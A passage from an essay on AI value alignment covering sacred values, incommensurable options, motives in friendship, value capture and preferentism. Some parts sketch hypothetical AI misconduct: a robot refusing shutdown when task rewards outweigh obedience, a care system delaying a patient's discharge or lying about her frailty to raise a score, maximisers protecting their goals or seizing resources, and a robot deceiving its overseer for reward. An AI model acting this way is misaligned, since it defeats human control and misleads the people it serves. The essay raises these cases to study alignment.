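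When people read statements about values they later refused to sell, the scans showed more activity in brain areas linked to judging right and wrong and to retrieving rules. Berns and colleagues conclude that people process sacred values as rules rather than by calculating costs and benefits. That fits the journalist better than it fits an Ana who ranks everything. But the same brain areas have other functions, so the auction is better evidence than the scans. Even the auction was a weak test of sacrifice. Each person received the average across all items, so refusing to sell one answer meant giving up at most about \$1.60.

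### Do people trade these values after all?

People accepted real money to change their answers more often than they had said they would when asked hypothetically. They may have overstated their commitment. But the hypothetical question was about giving up a belief for life, while the auction required only a signature.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, suspected that people call values absolute because they haven't thought of exceptions. They interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or removing dying patients' organs without consent. The students called 57 percent of these actions unacceptable however great the benefits. When the interviewer asked for counterexamples to these judgments, the students could think of one about half the time, but they changed only 10 percent of their answers.

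In a second experiment, another 50 people could choose from a list of possible justifications for similar actions. They accepted economic benefits in 11 percent of cases and saving a human life in 30 percent, while in 38 percent they could imagine no situation that would make the action acceptable. So some people who would not sell a value might still give it up for another value of the same kind. In further experiments by Baron and Leshner, people were less likely to treat a value as absolute when the harm was small or unlikely.

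*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a trade they had found outrageous once someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. A hospital director who refuses to put a price on a child's life may approve a budget that pays for some treatments and not others. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) argues that societies have to make such trades as the stakes rise, and inevitably put hidden prices on sacred values, because nobody can commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause.

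The sceptics are right that few values are absolute in every situation, but that does not mean people have a stable price for them. Suppose a man drives to work to save \$10, knowing that he has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian. If he is neutral about risk, his choice implies that avoiding a death is worth at most \$10 million to him. A system that applied this figure to his other choices would predict that he would kill a pedestrian for \$11 million. He would be horrified at the idea and probably would not do it, so the figure inferred from his driving is useless for predicting this choice.

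Baron and Leshner also note evidence that protected values concern people's own actions more than outcomes. People who want to protect forests are less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several. This looks like a constraint on action, since someone who ranked the survival of forests above everything else would destroy the one to save the others.

### Ruth Chang's proposal

Hanselmann and Tanner argue in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that sacred values often make decisions easier because they rule out the trade from the start. Sartre's student has no such help, since both of his options matter to him and neither is forbidden.

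The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, describes the options in such a choice as "on a par". They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically each is better in some respects, and they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. Unlike equally good options, they can remain on a par when one of them is slightly improved. Fighting may be on a par with staying at home, and so may a slightly better version of fighting, even though that version is plainly better than the original.

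Chang distinguishes hard choices from cases where people are uncertain, the options cannot be compared or a concept is vague. She thinks that in those other cases nothing about how the options relate forbids flipping a coin, but that flipping a coin in a hard choice is never permissible without some outside reason, such as lack of time. Her rule seems right for the student but too strict for a choice between two holidays. Wang thinks that picking at random between Lisbon and Barcelona can be entirely appropriate, even if the choice is hard.

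Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and pass them to people. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a recruitment system built on this idea. Most systems assume that one candidate must be better than, worse than or exactly as good as another. Chang's team wants to add a fourth possibility, that the choice is hard. If one applicant is more productive and another works better with colleagues, the system would send both to the hiring committee, which would decide what matters most for the job. The committee's decision would then influence how the system judges later applicants.

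In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang recommends resolving hard choices by commitment. Sen uses the word differently, to mean acting at a possible cost to oneself. On Chang's account, people who commit to one option can give themselves a reason for choosing it that they did not have before. If she is right, the committee is not discovering a weight that was there all along, and a machine cannot find the answer by studying its past decisions more closely, because the committee has not yet made the commitment.

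People may choose between options without deciding which value matters more, which is a problem for a system that learns its weights from their choices. A committee that hires the more productive candidate because it needs someone by Monday has not decided that productivity matters more than teamwork. If the system adjusts its weights anyway, it will judge every later applicant by a priority the committee never set. To prevent this, the committee would have to explain its choice as well as report it.

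The Oxford project uses simplified models and was planned to last a year. The team is also making a prototype app that helps people think through hard choices in their own lives. Chang acknowledges in the Cherwell interview that her solution will be expensive. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) add that fully autonomous robots could not use it, because they cannot create reasons by committing themselves.

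### How forced comparisons hide hard choices

Wang agrees with Chang that machines should be able to recognise hard choices but criticises her for not engaging with particular technologies. He focuses on the two usual ways of handling several objectives. A designer can combine them into a weighted sum, which always produces a winner or a tie, or use Pareto optimisation, which keeps every option that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another.

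A weighted sum cannot represent a hard choice, because it assumes a complete ranking. A Pareto list is too permissive. If the objectives are preventing atrocities and enjoying food, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be on the list because each does better on one objective, even though nobody would find it hard to choose between them. The list also does not show whether two options are equally good or incommensurable.

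Wang suggests using several reward models with slightly different weights and calling a choice hard when they disagree. Suppose that Lisbon scores 8 for affordability and 4 for architecture, while Barcelona scores 4 and 8. One model gives affordability a weight of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.6:

| Option | Affordability | Architecture | Score with weight 0.4 | Score with weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
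| Barcelona | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Lisbon | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Slightly cheaper Lisbon | 8.5 | 4 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Much cheaper Lisbon | 11 | 4 | 6.8 | 8.2 |

The models rank Lisbon and Barcelona differently, and they still do after a small discount on Lisbon, as the small-improvement argument requires. After a large discount, both rank Lisbon first. With any sensible weights, all the models would rank preventing the Holocaust above the cake. But someone still has to decide which weights are sensible, and the proposal draws a sharp line between easy and hard choices, which in this example falls where Lisbon's affordability score passes 10. Wang presents the idea as a concept and has not tested it.

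Forced choices make it harder to find out which weights are reasonable. A traveller who books a trip to Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it at random, or may have started without a preference and formed one by thinking it over. Wang points out that her booking looks the same in each case.

### When a rational person looks unreliable

Benavoli and colleagues model a person who must choose between options even though she has no settled way of weighing her two utility functions, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. Each time she compares two options, she uses a weight $w$ that varies around some average, and picks the option with the higher value of $w\nu_1 + (1-w)\nu_2$.

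In the holiday example, let $w$ be the weight the traveller puts on affordability, with an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1. She picks Lisbon whenever $w$ is above 0.5, which happens about 69 percent of the time. At her average weight, Lisbon scores 6.2 and Barcelona 5.8, so an observer who assumes a single utility function will conclude that she prefers Lisbon and picks Barcelona by mistake the other 31 percent of the time. Neither choice is a mistake, and she would never choose an option that was worse in both respects.

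Her inconsistency does leave a clue. Suppose she compares Lisbon with a version of the same trip that scores 0.4 lower for both affordability and architecture. The average difference is again 0.4, but now she picks the better trip every time, since no weight could favour the other one. Ordinary noise would make her equally unreliable in both comparisons. Benavoli and colleagues derive a formula in which her apparent unreliability grows when the two utilities pull in opposite directions:

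$$P(x \succ y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,d_1 + (1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1 - d_2|}\right).$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the advantages of $x$ over $y$ on the two utilities, $t$ is the average weight, $\tau$ is how much the weight varies, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. For Lisbon and Barcelona, $d_1 = 4$ and $d_2 = -4$, so the probability is $\Phi(0.5) \approx 0.69$.

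This affects whether a machine leaves decisions to people. Benavoli and colleagues consider a robot that can act at once, do nothing or let the person decide. If the robot is certain that Lisbon is worth 6.2 to the traveller and Barcelona 5.8, booking Lisbon for her scores 6.2. Letting her choose scores about 6.1 on average, because she will sometimes choose Barcelona. So the robot books Lisbon, because it has mistaken a real conflict between her values for carelessness.

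Uncertainty about a person's utility can give a robot a reason to ask her. In 1,000 simulations of a person with a single utility function, a robot that learned only a best estimate from 30 noisy choices never left the decision to the person, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. But if a person has no single ranking, uncertainty alone would not correct a robot's assumption that she does.

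### Keeping the values separate

Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose letting people answer that they cannot compare two options, an answer that raters of language models usually can't give. The robot then learns a vector of utilities for each option, such as $(8, 4)$ for Lisbon and $(4, 8)$ for Barcelona, without adding them up. In one simulated example, 100 choices that allowed this answer were enough to recover the shape of two hidden utilities. When utilities are vectors, leaving the decision to a rational person is never worse than acting for her, even if the robot already knows both of her utilities.

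Raters would have to use the "cannot compare" answer correctly, and Wang doubts that ordinary raters can reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. A rater who clicks it may be tired or may not understand the question. Asking whether a small improvement to one option would make the rater choose it could help, though it would take longer.

A vector can also represent lexical priority. Ana's options would have a score for her friend's safety and another for money, and the second would count only when the first was equal:

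$$(a_1, a_2) \succ (b_1, b_2) \quad \text{if } a_1 > b_1, \text{ or if } a_1 = b_1 \text{ and } a_2 > b_2 .$$

Benavoli and colleagues call such preferences non-Archimedean. On an Archimedean scale, enough small gains always outweigh a large one, but for her no amount of money outweighs her friend's safety.

Giving one value lexical priority, so that no amount of another can outweigh it, is one way to design a robot that lets people switch it off. Suppose instead that obeying an order to shut down earns 100 points and finishing a task earns 40. A robot with one or two tasks left will obey, but a robot with three will not, because the tasks are worth 120. A larger bonus for obeying only increases the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. If obedience has lexical priority, no number of tasks is enough, and the robot can still choose sensibly between tasks when nobody has told it to stop.

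Putting one rule above all others works badly when the rule is vague. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot that put "do not kill" first might refuse to fetch coffee by car, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They think an order to shut down is easier to put first because it is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.

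### Acting without a complete ranking

A system that keeps values separate will sometimes have no best option. Benavoli and colleagues' robot takes no action when it is undecided, but doing nothing is also a choice and may be the worst one. For example, a donated liver will deteriorate while the system considers whether to send it to the sickest patient or the nearest one.

Asking a person to decide works when there is time. Wang warns that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous. Frequent questions would also wear people down, and answers given without thinking provide little guidance.

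Picking at random is quick but can go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose an assistant has booked the slightly cheaper Lisbon trip. It swaps this for Barcelona, since neither is better, and then swaps Barcelona for the more expensive Lisbon trip, since again neither is better. Each swap looks acceptable, but the traveller ends up paying more for the same holiday. The assistant can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse.

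When urgent decisions recur, people can settle the trade-off in advance. Wang describes a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues that simulated hundreds of policies for allocating livers in the United States. The simulations showed how each policy would affect deaths, regional fairness and transport distances, and ruled out those that were worse in every respect. The researchers left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once they choose, a computer can rank patients within moments using fixed weights. Because those weights record a decision that people made and can revise, a system that later learned from the allocations would be wrong to treat the weights as the true exchange rate between fairness and lives.

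## Does treating people as goal-seekers leave out what they value in acting?

A system that keeps Ana's values separate may still treat each one as an amount of something the world should contain. Suppose her friend Marta is in hospital. Ana has visited twice, and Marta was more cheerful after both visits. Ana's assistant infers from this that she wants Marta to be cheerful. It predicts that another visit from Ana would raise Marta's mood by 5 points on some scale, and that a visit from a very funny former colleague of Marta's would raise it by 8. The ward allows one visitor that evening, so the assistant books the colleague and tells Ana that she can stay at home.

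By the assistant's measure, Ana got more than she could have achieved herself, and she saved the bus fare. But she will probably feel that it misunderstood her. She wanted Marta to feel better, but she also wanted to go and see her, out of friendship. No visit by the colleague could give her that. If much of what people value lies in how and why they act, a machine that delivers the outcome can miss most of it.

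### The friend who came because it was best

Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, argued that people cannot be motivated by what these theories call valuable and still achieve what is valuable. In one of his examples, you are in hospital recovering from a long illness, bored and restless, when Smith comes across town to visit you again. You thank him warmly, and he protests that he always tries to do what he thinks is his duty. You take this for modesty until it becomes clear that he means it literally. He came because he thought he ought to, or perhaps because he knew nobody who needed cheering up more and was easier to cheer up than you.

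A Smith who picks the person easiest to cheer up reasons much as the assistant does, and he would have gone to the next ward if there had been a better candidate there. Stocker thinks that in love and friendship, the other person has to be part of what one values. Someone who aims at pleasure, or at goodness in general, values a friend as a source of it, and anyone who supplied the same amount would do just as well. People motivated by such a theory would therefore lose the friendships it tells them to value.

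Smith's visit is no better as an act of friendship if he comes out of duty, even though duty gave the clearest cases of self-sacrifice earlier. Visiting may be a far greater sacrifice for him than for Ana, but most patients would still rather see Ana. In Stocker's view, duty matters among friends and relatives mainly when affection has weakened, because it then ensures a minimum of what affection would have provided. He doesn't claim that motives always matter, since people can feed the sick or change a tyre well for any reason.

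A defender of these theories can recommend an indirect strategy, in which people care about their friends directly and the theory only justifies the result. Stocker replies that people would then have to keep their real justification out of mind. He imagines an egoist who forgets his egoism in order to love someone, and who needs a mental alarm clock to remind him now and then to check whether love still benefits him. Woodcock (2010), in *Moral Schizophrenia and the Paradox of Friendship*, answers that a split between reasons and motives need not be so disruptive. That seems right for many people. A mother, for example, can believe that parental love is good for society without loving her children for society's sake.

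Bernard Williams made a similar point about a man who can rescue only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. She might hope that he would save her simply because she is his wife. If he also reflects that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". The same would be true of Ana if, before setting out, she had compared the effects that she and the colleague could each expect to have on Marta's mood.

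The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* connects this with his broader criticism of consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes makes acts right or wrong. Williams thought consequentialists did not care whether a state of affairs consists of a person's action or only results from it. The assistant's records also omit this distinction, since they have an entry for Marta's mood but none for who went to see her.

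### Taking part

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) makes a similar criticism of Stuart Russell's approach, which he thinks reduces ethics to prediction and optimisation. Tasioulas wants an ethics of AI that recognises many values, including incommensurable ones, and gives weight to procedures and participation.

Tasioulas makes his argument about procedures by comparing two uses of AI. In cancer diagnosis, accuracy may be all that matters, and patients can be largely indifferent to whether a doctor or a program makes the diagnosis. In criminal sentencing, he thinks using a robot judge would sacrifice something important even if its sentences were less biased. A human judge is a fellow citizen who can give the defendant intelligible reasons and answer for the decision. But the defendant may disagree if the human judge's bias would add two years to the sentence,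 so the value of the procedure has to be weighed against the value of the result.

Participation concerns what makes a life go well. Tasioulas holds that successful engagement with valuable pursuits is at the core of well-being. If well-being were instead a state such as pleasure or satisfied preferences, people could receive it passively, for instance from a government that put a happiness drug in the water supply. He applies his view to people who lose their jobs to automation. A basic income would replace their wages, but not the fulfilment they got from working, unless they could find the same fulfilment in art, friendship, play or religion.

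On this view, the assistant took something from Ana that she couldn't get back from any report about Marta's mood. But it would be doing Ana a favour if it found the best program for reading Marta's scans, because Ana doesn't want to read them herself and Marta's friendship with the radiologist isn't at stake.

### Promoting friendship in a friendly way

Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) is more radical. Grietzer argues that rational people don't direct their actions at final goals, and that rational AIs shouldn't either. In his view, people follow practices, such as mathematics, art and friendship. A practice includes actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions and the resources they need. Actions that are good by a practice's standards tend to lead to more such actions. His formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". If Ana sits with Marta and admits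 that she was frightened too, she is being a good friend and also making it easier for Marta to confide in her next month.

Grietzer takes his main example from the mathematician Terence Tao, who has described the best mathematics as part of a larger story that generates more good mathematics. Tao also observed that work which is good in one way, such as an elegant proof, tends to lead to work that is good in other ways. Grietzer takes this as evidence that the larger story is worth caring about for itself. Someone who thinks in terms of means and ends might conclude instead that the story matters only because it produces elegant proofs and strong theorems. But if friendship turns out to be good for people's health, that is no reason to think of it as a form of medicine.

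This only works for activities with the right causal structure. In mathematics, the excellent things a mathematician can do as a mathematician must be roughly those that do most for excellent mathematics in future. Grietzer says "roughly" because there are odd exceptions. If a billionaire promised mathematics 100 billion dollars on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, that dull calculation would be the most useful mathematics to do. The comparison must also be limited to mathematical actions, because a mathematician might do more for future mathematics by seizing a government's budget to fund it than by proving theorems.

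Grietzer thinks an ordinary optimiser cannot adopt such a practice as its target, a problem he calls a "type mismatch". Part of the problem is that people influence a practice mainly by contributing to it, which filters their mistakes. A scientist who is sure of a theory publishes her evidence, and others can find any flaw in it. If she wanted only to maximise belief in the truth, she might use fraud, threats and bribes whenever they worked better. Grietzer cites an argument by the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright that a community of truth-maximising scientists would predictably behave like this. They would then lose their means of discovering which of them was wrong.

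The other part of the mismatch is that an optimiser has to compare amounts of what it values. If it values philosophy, it has to determine whether a universe filled with copies of ancient Athens would contain more philosophy than a universe with one long tradition. Grietzer considers this a bad question with only arbitrary answers. A philosopher never has to ask it, because she needs to compare only the directions her own work might take. Similarly, Ana can decide to visit Marta without knowing how much friendship there is in her life or whether a second Marta would double it.

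### When the score takes over

An assistant that measures the wrong thing can also change what Ana cares about. Suppose it sends her Marta's mood score after each visit. Ana is pleased with a 7 and worried by a 4. After a few weeks she tells more jokes and no longer asks about the pain, because talking about it lowers the score.

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes how this happens. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Something in her surroundings, often an institution, gives her a simplified version of them, typically a number. That version then comes to dominate her decisions without her adjusting it. Nguyen gives the example of a relative who went on a long European holiday with two old friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera and cancelled dinners because they had not yet walked enough.

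His larger example comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Applicants used to ask themselves what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, since some schools specialised in research, others in corporate law and others in serving poor communities. After a magazine began to rank the schools, most applicants seemed to assume they should go to the highest-ranked one that would take them. Schools that kept to a distinctive mission fell in the ranking and then lost donations, and most of them gave up that mission.

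Nguyen objects to value capture because an institution's measure has to be easy to count and the same for everyone, so it is unlikely to suit a particular person. He accepts that most of our values come from outside, beginning with parents, friends or teachers, and that value capture can be voluntary, since many people buy a Fitbit for the motivation. When he took up rock climbing, he aimed at ever harder climbs, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He began to enjoy it when he aimed at climbing elegantly instead. He could make that change only because he was still willing to adjust his goal based on how it felt to pursue it.

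Ana might still say that friendship matters more to her than any score. Nguyen calls her situation "application capture", in which a person describes her values as before but uses the metric to judge whether she has lived up to them. This makes value learning harder, because once Ana visits to raise the number, her behaviour fits the assistant's first guess about her better than it did at the start. Checking the assistant's model against her choices would then appear to confirm it.

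### The four theses of preferentism

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues break preferentism down into four theses, which can be applied to the hospital visit:

| Thesis | The assistant's version |
|---|---|
| People's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent | Ana visits because visiting scores highest for her |
| To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI by this standard | The assistant should compare visitors by their expected scores |
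| An AI aligned with one person maximises the satisfaction of that person's preferences | It books the visitor whom Ana's function ranks highest |
| An AI aligned with several people maximises their preferences taken together | It adds in Marta's preferences and the colleague's |

They describe these as a cluster of views, and think that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

Some of their objections to the first thesis are familiar by now, such as that people err in systematic ways and that some values have no common scale. Another is that preferences are thin, because they record that one option ranks above another but leave out why. Kindness, loyalty and honesty are what philosophers call thick concepts, because they describe an act as well as approving or disapproving of it. Ana prefers to visit Marta because she thinks that Marta is lonely, that staying away would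 be cold and that she said she would come.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The first two stages matter for predicting what she will want in a new situation. If Marta has just fallen asleep, Ana's reasons for visiting would lead her to leave a note and go home, but a machine that knows only that Ana prefers to visit has no basis for predicting this. To apply a value such as helpfulness, a machine also has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act contributed to it, because it can't simply observe whether an act was helpful.

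A literature survey by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, gives some evidence of how common preferentism is among researchers. They started from four influential papers, most of them about training models on human preferences, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by number of citations and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two of the five co-authors read each of the remaining 94 papers and answered 13 questions about it.

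By their count, 79 percent of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 percent, while 9 percent treated principles as the basis. The technical approach in 87 percent involved utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. Only 3 percent gave a thick description of any value, meaning one that placed it in the lives of the people who held it.

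These figures are inexact because the readers often disagreed. They agreed 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined value, but much of that agreement could have come from chance. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.22. Such scores tend to be low when most answers are the same, and a measure that adjusts for this gave 0.50. The readers agreed only 53 percent of the time on whether a paper's account of values was thick or thin.

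The choice of starting papers also affects the result. Papers that cite work on learning from preferences are likely to use preferences, and Smart and colleagues find the 87 percent unsurprising because reinforcement learning from human feedback involves maximising a reward. Researchers can also use preferences as data without believing that values are only preferences. In one of the four starting papers, the OpenAI team wrote that it had aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The review is good evidence that a large and much-cited body of work leaves the meaning of "values" unstated, but weaker evidence about what the researchers believe values are.

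### Writing the manner into the function

A preferentist can reply that the assistant merely had a bad utility function. It scored Marta's mood when it should have scored everything Ana cared about, including who visited and why. Write a whole history as

$$\xi = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots, s_T, a_T),$$

which lists each state of the world and each action in order. An ordinary reward function scores one moment at a time and adds up the results, so that $U(\xi) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t)$. A utility function over histories can give any number to any sequence. It might give 10 to a history in which Ana visits out of friendship, 6 to one in which the colleague goes and 3 to one in which Ana goes grudgingly. An assistant that maximised this function would offer Ana a lift.

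A function over histories can depend on whether Ana promised to come, because the promise is part of the history. It can also distinguish what Ana does from what she brings about, as Williams wanted, and give a human judge's sentence a higher score than an identical one from a machine. Grietzer concedes in his notes that any way of acting, including the ones he recommends, can be rewritten as maximising some utility function, although he thinks the function would look unnatural. Incommensurable values aside, then, critics cannot refute the preferentist by finding an act that no function fits.

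As with redescribing the options in a fruit bowl, a function this flexible fits everything, so we learn nothing about Ana from it until someone restricts it. Grietzer offers a useful restriction, counting an agent as consequentialist if the value it assigns to a history hardly depends on whether it performs a given act, when everything else in the history stays the same. The assistant's original function meets this condition because it depends only on Marta's mood. Ana does not meet it, because it matters to her whether she went, even if Marta would have been equally cheerful either way.

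A function over histories is also very hard to learn. If Ana does one of four things each day for 30 days, there are $4^{30}$ possible sequences, or about a billion billion, and she will live through only one of them. A reward function with 100 states and four actions needs only 400 numbers, one for each pair of state and action. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that reward functions are useful in practice largely because they are compact, and that many functions over histories would take too long even to compute.

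One compromise they recommend is the reward machine, which records a few facts about the past and lets the scores depend on them. If it records only whether Ana has promised to visit, staying at home can score −5 after a promise and 0 otherwise, and the 400 numbers become 800. Promises are easy to represent once somebody has noticed that they matter, but motives are harder, because a list of states and actions doesn't show whether a visitor had Ana's motive or Smith's. The states would have to include what people think and feel, and the machine would need a way to detect this other than watching who visits.

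Suppose a designer solves all this and writes down the right function. If Smith adopted it, he would visit you because the function gives the highest score to a history in which a friend visits from affection. He would still not be visiting from affection. He might try to develop affection because it would raise the score, but if he succeeded, he would no longer be visiting for the score. Ana is different because the function only describes her, and she never consults it.

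An assistant that does consult the function need not share Ana's motive, as long as it leaves her room to act on it. The objection is therefore weak against a machine that offers lifts, but much stronger against one that is supposed to be the friend or has power over the things the function counts. If every affectionate visit adds 10 points, a system that managed Marta's treatment could raise the total by delaying her discharge, because a longer illness means more visits. Its designers could subtract points for delay, but they would then have to think of the other routes to a high score, such as telling Ana that Marta is frailer than she is.

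Grietzer proposes a function with a shape that discourages such schemes. For a quality such as kindness, it is

$$U(a) = f\big(x(a)\big) + g\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid a]\big),$$

where $x(a)$ is how kind the act $a$ is and $\mathbb{E}[X \mid a]$ is how much kindness the agent expects from its own later acts if it does $a$. Both $f$ and $g$ have upper limits, and the limit on $g$ is lower. Say that $f$ can reach 10 and $g$ can reach 3. Offering Ana a lift might score 8 for present kindness and 1 for future kindness, a total of 9. Delaying Marta's discharge might score 1 for present kindness, and however many kind acts it made possible later, they could add no more than 3.

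The agent will still accept a slightly unkind act for a large gain in future kindness, and nothing in the formula stops it from repeating the trade. The formula also needs a reliable rating of kindness. Grietzer suggests starting with a rating from a language model, training an agent on it, and using that agent to build a better rating, with human experts judging whether the rating has improved. He presents the formula as a first attempt and reports no experiments. A visitor who made this calculation at the bedside would still be somewhat like Smith, though he would not keep anyone in hospital to get more visits.

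### Practices also need goals

Ana has to catch the right bus and arrive before visiting hours end. She also wants the visit to do Marta good. If she didn't care whether it did, she would be performing a ritual. A visit that left Marta miserable would be a failure, however loyal Ana felt. If Marta can have only one visitor and badly wants to see her old colleague, a good friend would stay away so that he can visit.

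The critics accept most of this. Grietzer says that mathematicians work to advance mathematics and that novelists revise chapters to improve their manuscripts. Nguyen doesn't object to simple targets that people keep under review. Someone who wants to feel better in her body can count steps for a few months, check whether it helps, and drop the target if it doesn't. So both sides agree that goals are important to a practice, but they disagree about whether the practice is only a way of reaching them.

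Where a practice ends is less clear. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines, and whether an AI mathematician is doing it when it harvests the Earth for computing power. He thinks practices may have natural boundaries that exclude harvesting the Earth, but he does not claim to have identified them. Nearly every practice also depends on supporting work, such as building offices for mathematicians or giving therapy to couples. He imagines an AI marriage therapist on Mars that looks after one couple very well and strips the Earth for computing power to do it better.

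His solution is to treat kindness, honesty and respect as practices that govern how one does everything else. This makes the proposal more plausible, but the safety of an AI mathematician would then depend on its kindness as well as its devotion to mathematics. It also gives a hospital choosing between a new scanner and longer visiting hours little guidance beyond advice to choose carefully, kindly and accountably.

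### Would such an AI be capable and stable?

Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, expects powerful future AIs to be ruthless consequentialists by default. In a discussion below the essay, he argues that an AI stays close to what people already know if its abilities come from imitating people or from know-how its designers build in. To go well beyond that, he thinks, it has to search for whatever achieves the result. His example is AlphaZero, which plays Go far better than any human. He says nobody knows how to reach that level without techniques that produce maximisers.

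The example also fits Grietzer's view. AlphaZero searches for the best move among legal moves, so it can win only by playing Go well. It optimises within a practice, much as a mathematician looks for the best thing to do in mathematics. This is easy in Go because the rules define exactly which actions count as moves. A system that runs a company or looks after a patient has no such exact rules, and its ability to search widely may well conflict with its respect for boundaries.

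The two also differ about stability. Byrnes notes that an agent that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep wanting it until the job is done, so a maximiser will try to protect its goals from change. People are less protective and often welcome changes in their values. Grietzer thinks the maximiser's efforts to protect its goals may backfire. He imagines a government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy and increases the police budget whenever the police report finding an enemy. The police may grow until they distort the government that created them. Promoting democracy democratically avoids this, because each success strengthens the habits that produced it.

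That is a reasonable argument for practices in good condition. But bad habits can also reinforce themselves, and Grietzer allows that some forms of "anti-excellence" can spread just as powerfully. Two friends who flatter each other, for example, will find it easier to keep doing so. Neither writer has tested which kind of agent keeps its values longer.

### Why people are not ruthless maximisers

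Byrnes mainly asks why people so often fail to behave like the maximisers he expects AIs to be. He attributes this to a part of the brain's reward system that he calls Approval Reward. We feel good when someone who is paying attention to us seems pleased, and bad when they seem displeased. The effect spreads to situations where we only imagine what that person would think, so people come to take pride in following norms even when nobody is watching.

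Byrnes thinks that someone who saves for three months to buy a car usually enjoys saving even before she has the car, because she is proud of her self-control and tells her friends about it, or imagines telling them. Ana, too, may feel on the bus that she is being a good friend, before she knows whether the visit will cheer Marta up. She won't have that feeling if the assistant sends the colleague instead.

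Byrnes argues that an ordinary reward for good behaviour would not have the same effect. If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever he noticed his robot following the rules, the robot would learn to want him to notice it following the rules, and it might deceive him to achieve this. Approval Reward responds to a person's own thoughts and plans as well as to what others can see. This would help explain why people care about their motives, and why a reward function fitted to their visible behaviour might omit that concern.

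On this account, a reward signal may have taught Ana to care about her friends, but she may now visit Marta simply because she cares about them, not to win approval. The account is still a hypothesis, which Byrnes supports mostly with everyday examples, and the cell groups in the hypothalamus on which he bases it are also hypothetical.

Whether an AI would have anything similar depends on how people build it. Byrnes sees signs of it in language models, which learn by imitating people, but takes no side on whether it would last as the models became more powerful. Agents trained purely by reinforcement learning would lack it unless their designers put it in, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that. He also strongly doubts that it would keep a very capable AI in check. One reader of his essay reported replacing the person whose approval they used to imagine with a fictional character they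 chose, and then feeling proud of selfish acts that had almost never made them proud before.

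## What do language models learn about altruism and duty from human judgements?

Language models learn how people treat each other from human-written text, and developers then adjust the models using human ratings. Suppose a user writes that her brother has asked to borrow her holiday savings. One answer encourages her to lend him the money, another suggests that she keep it, and a rater prefers the first.

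The record shows which answer she chose but not why. She may think that siblings should help each other, she may have liked the warmer tone, or she may have been unable to decide and picked one because she had to. The savings belong to someone else, so the choice cost her nothing, and a rating like hers is evidence of what someone approves of when another person pays. Ana's gifts cost her four dollars each, so they are some evidence of what she will give up for a stranger.

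A developer might claim that a model trained on such ratings can predict how people behave when generosity requires sacrifice, that it behaves generously itself, or that it has learned people's reasons for being generous. Evidence for one claim may not support the others. A cynic can predict other people's kindness very well without being kind, and a child may share sweets only because everyone else does. Someone who has learned the reason for lending money to a brother also knows when that reason no longer applies, for example if he wants the money for gambling.

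### Values and surface features

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can work out the value behind a person's choices. They showed each model a series of choices that a user had made between two AI assistants. For instance, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that puts justice first and writes informally. These choices don't show whether the user cares about avoiding harm or just likes formal prose. To separate the two, the researchers asked the model whether this user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that puts justice first.

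Some of the values came from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties, which includes keeping promises and making up for past wrongs. Others, such as benevolence and tradition, came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The surface features were stylistic features that people had rated as shallow.

Across more than 100,000 answers, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta went by the value only 30 percent of the time. Every model did worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Seeing 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average to 33 percent. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent, perhaps because they often reasoned about the surface features. Fidelity, the duty to keep promises, was among the values they picked up least often. If every stranger Ana helped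 had also happened to write her a polite note, a model like these would probably expect her to favour polite strangers over needy ones.

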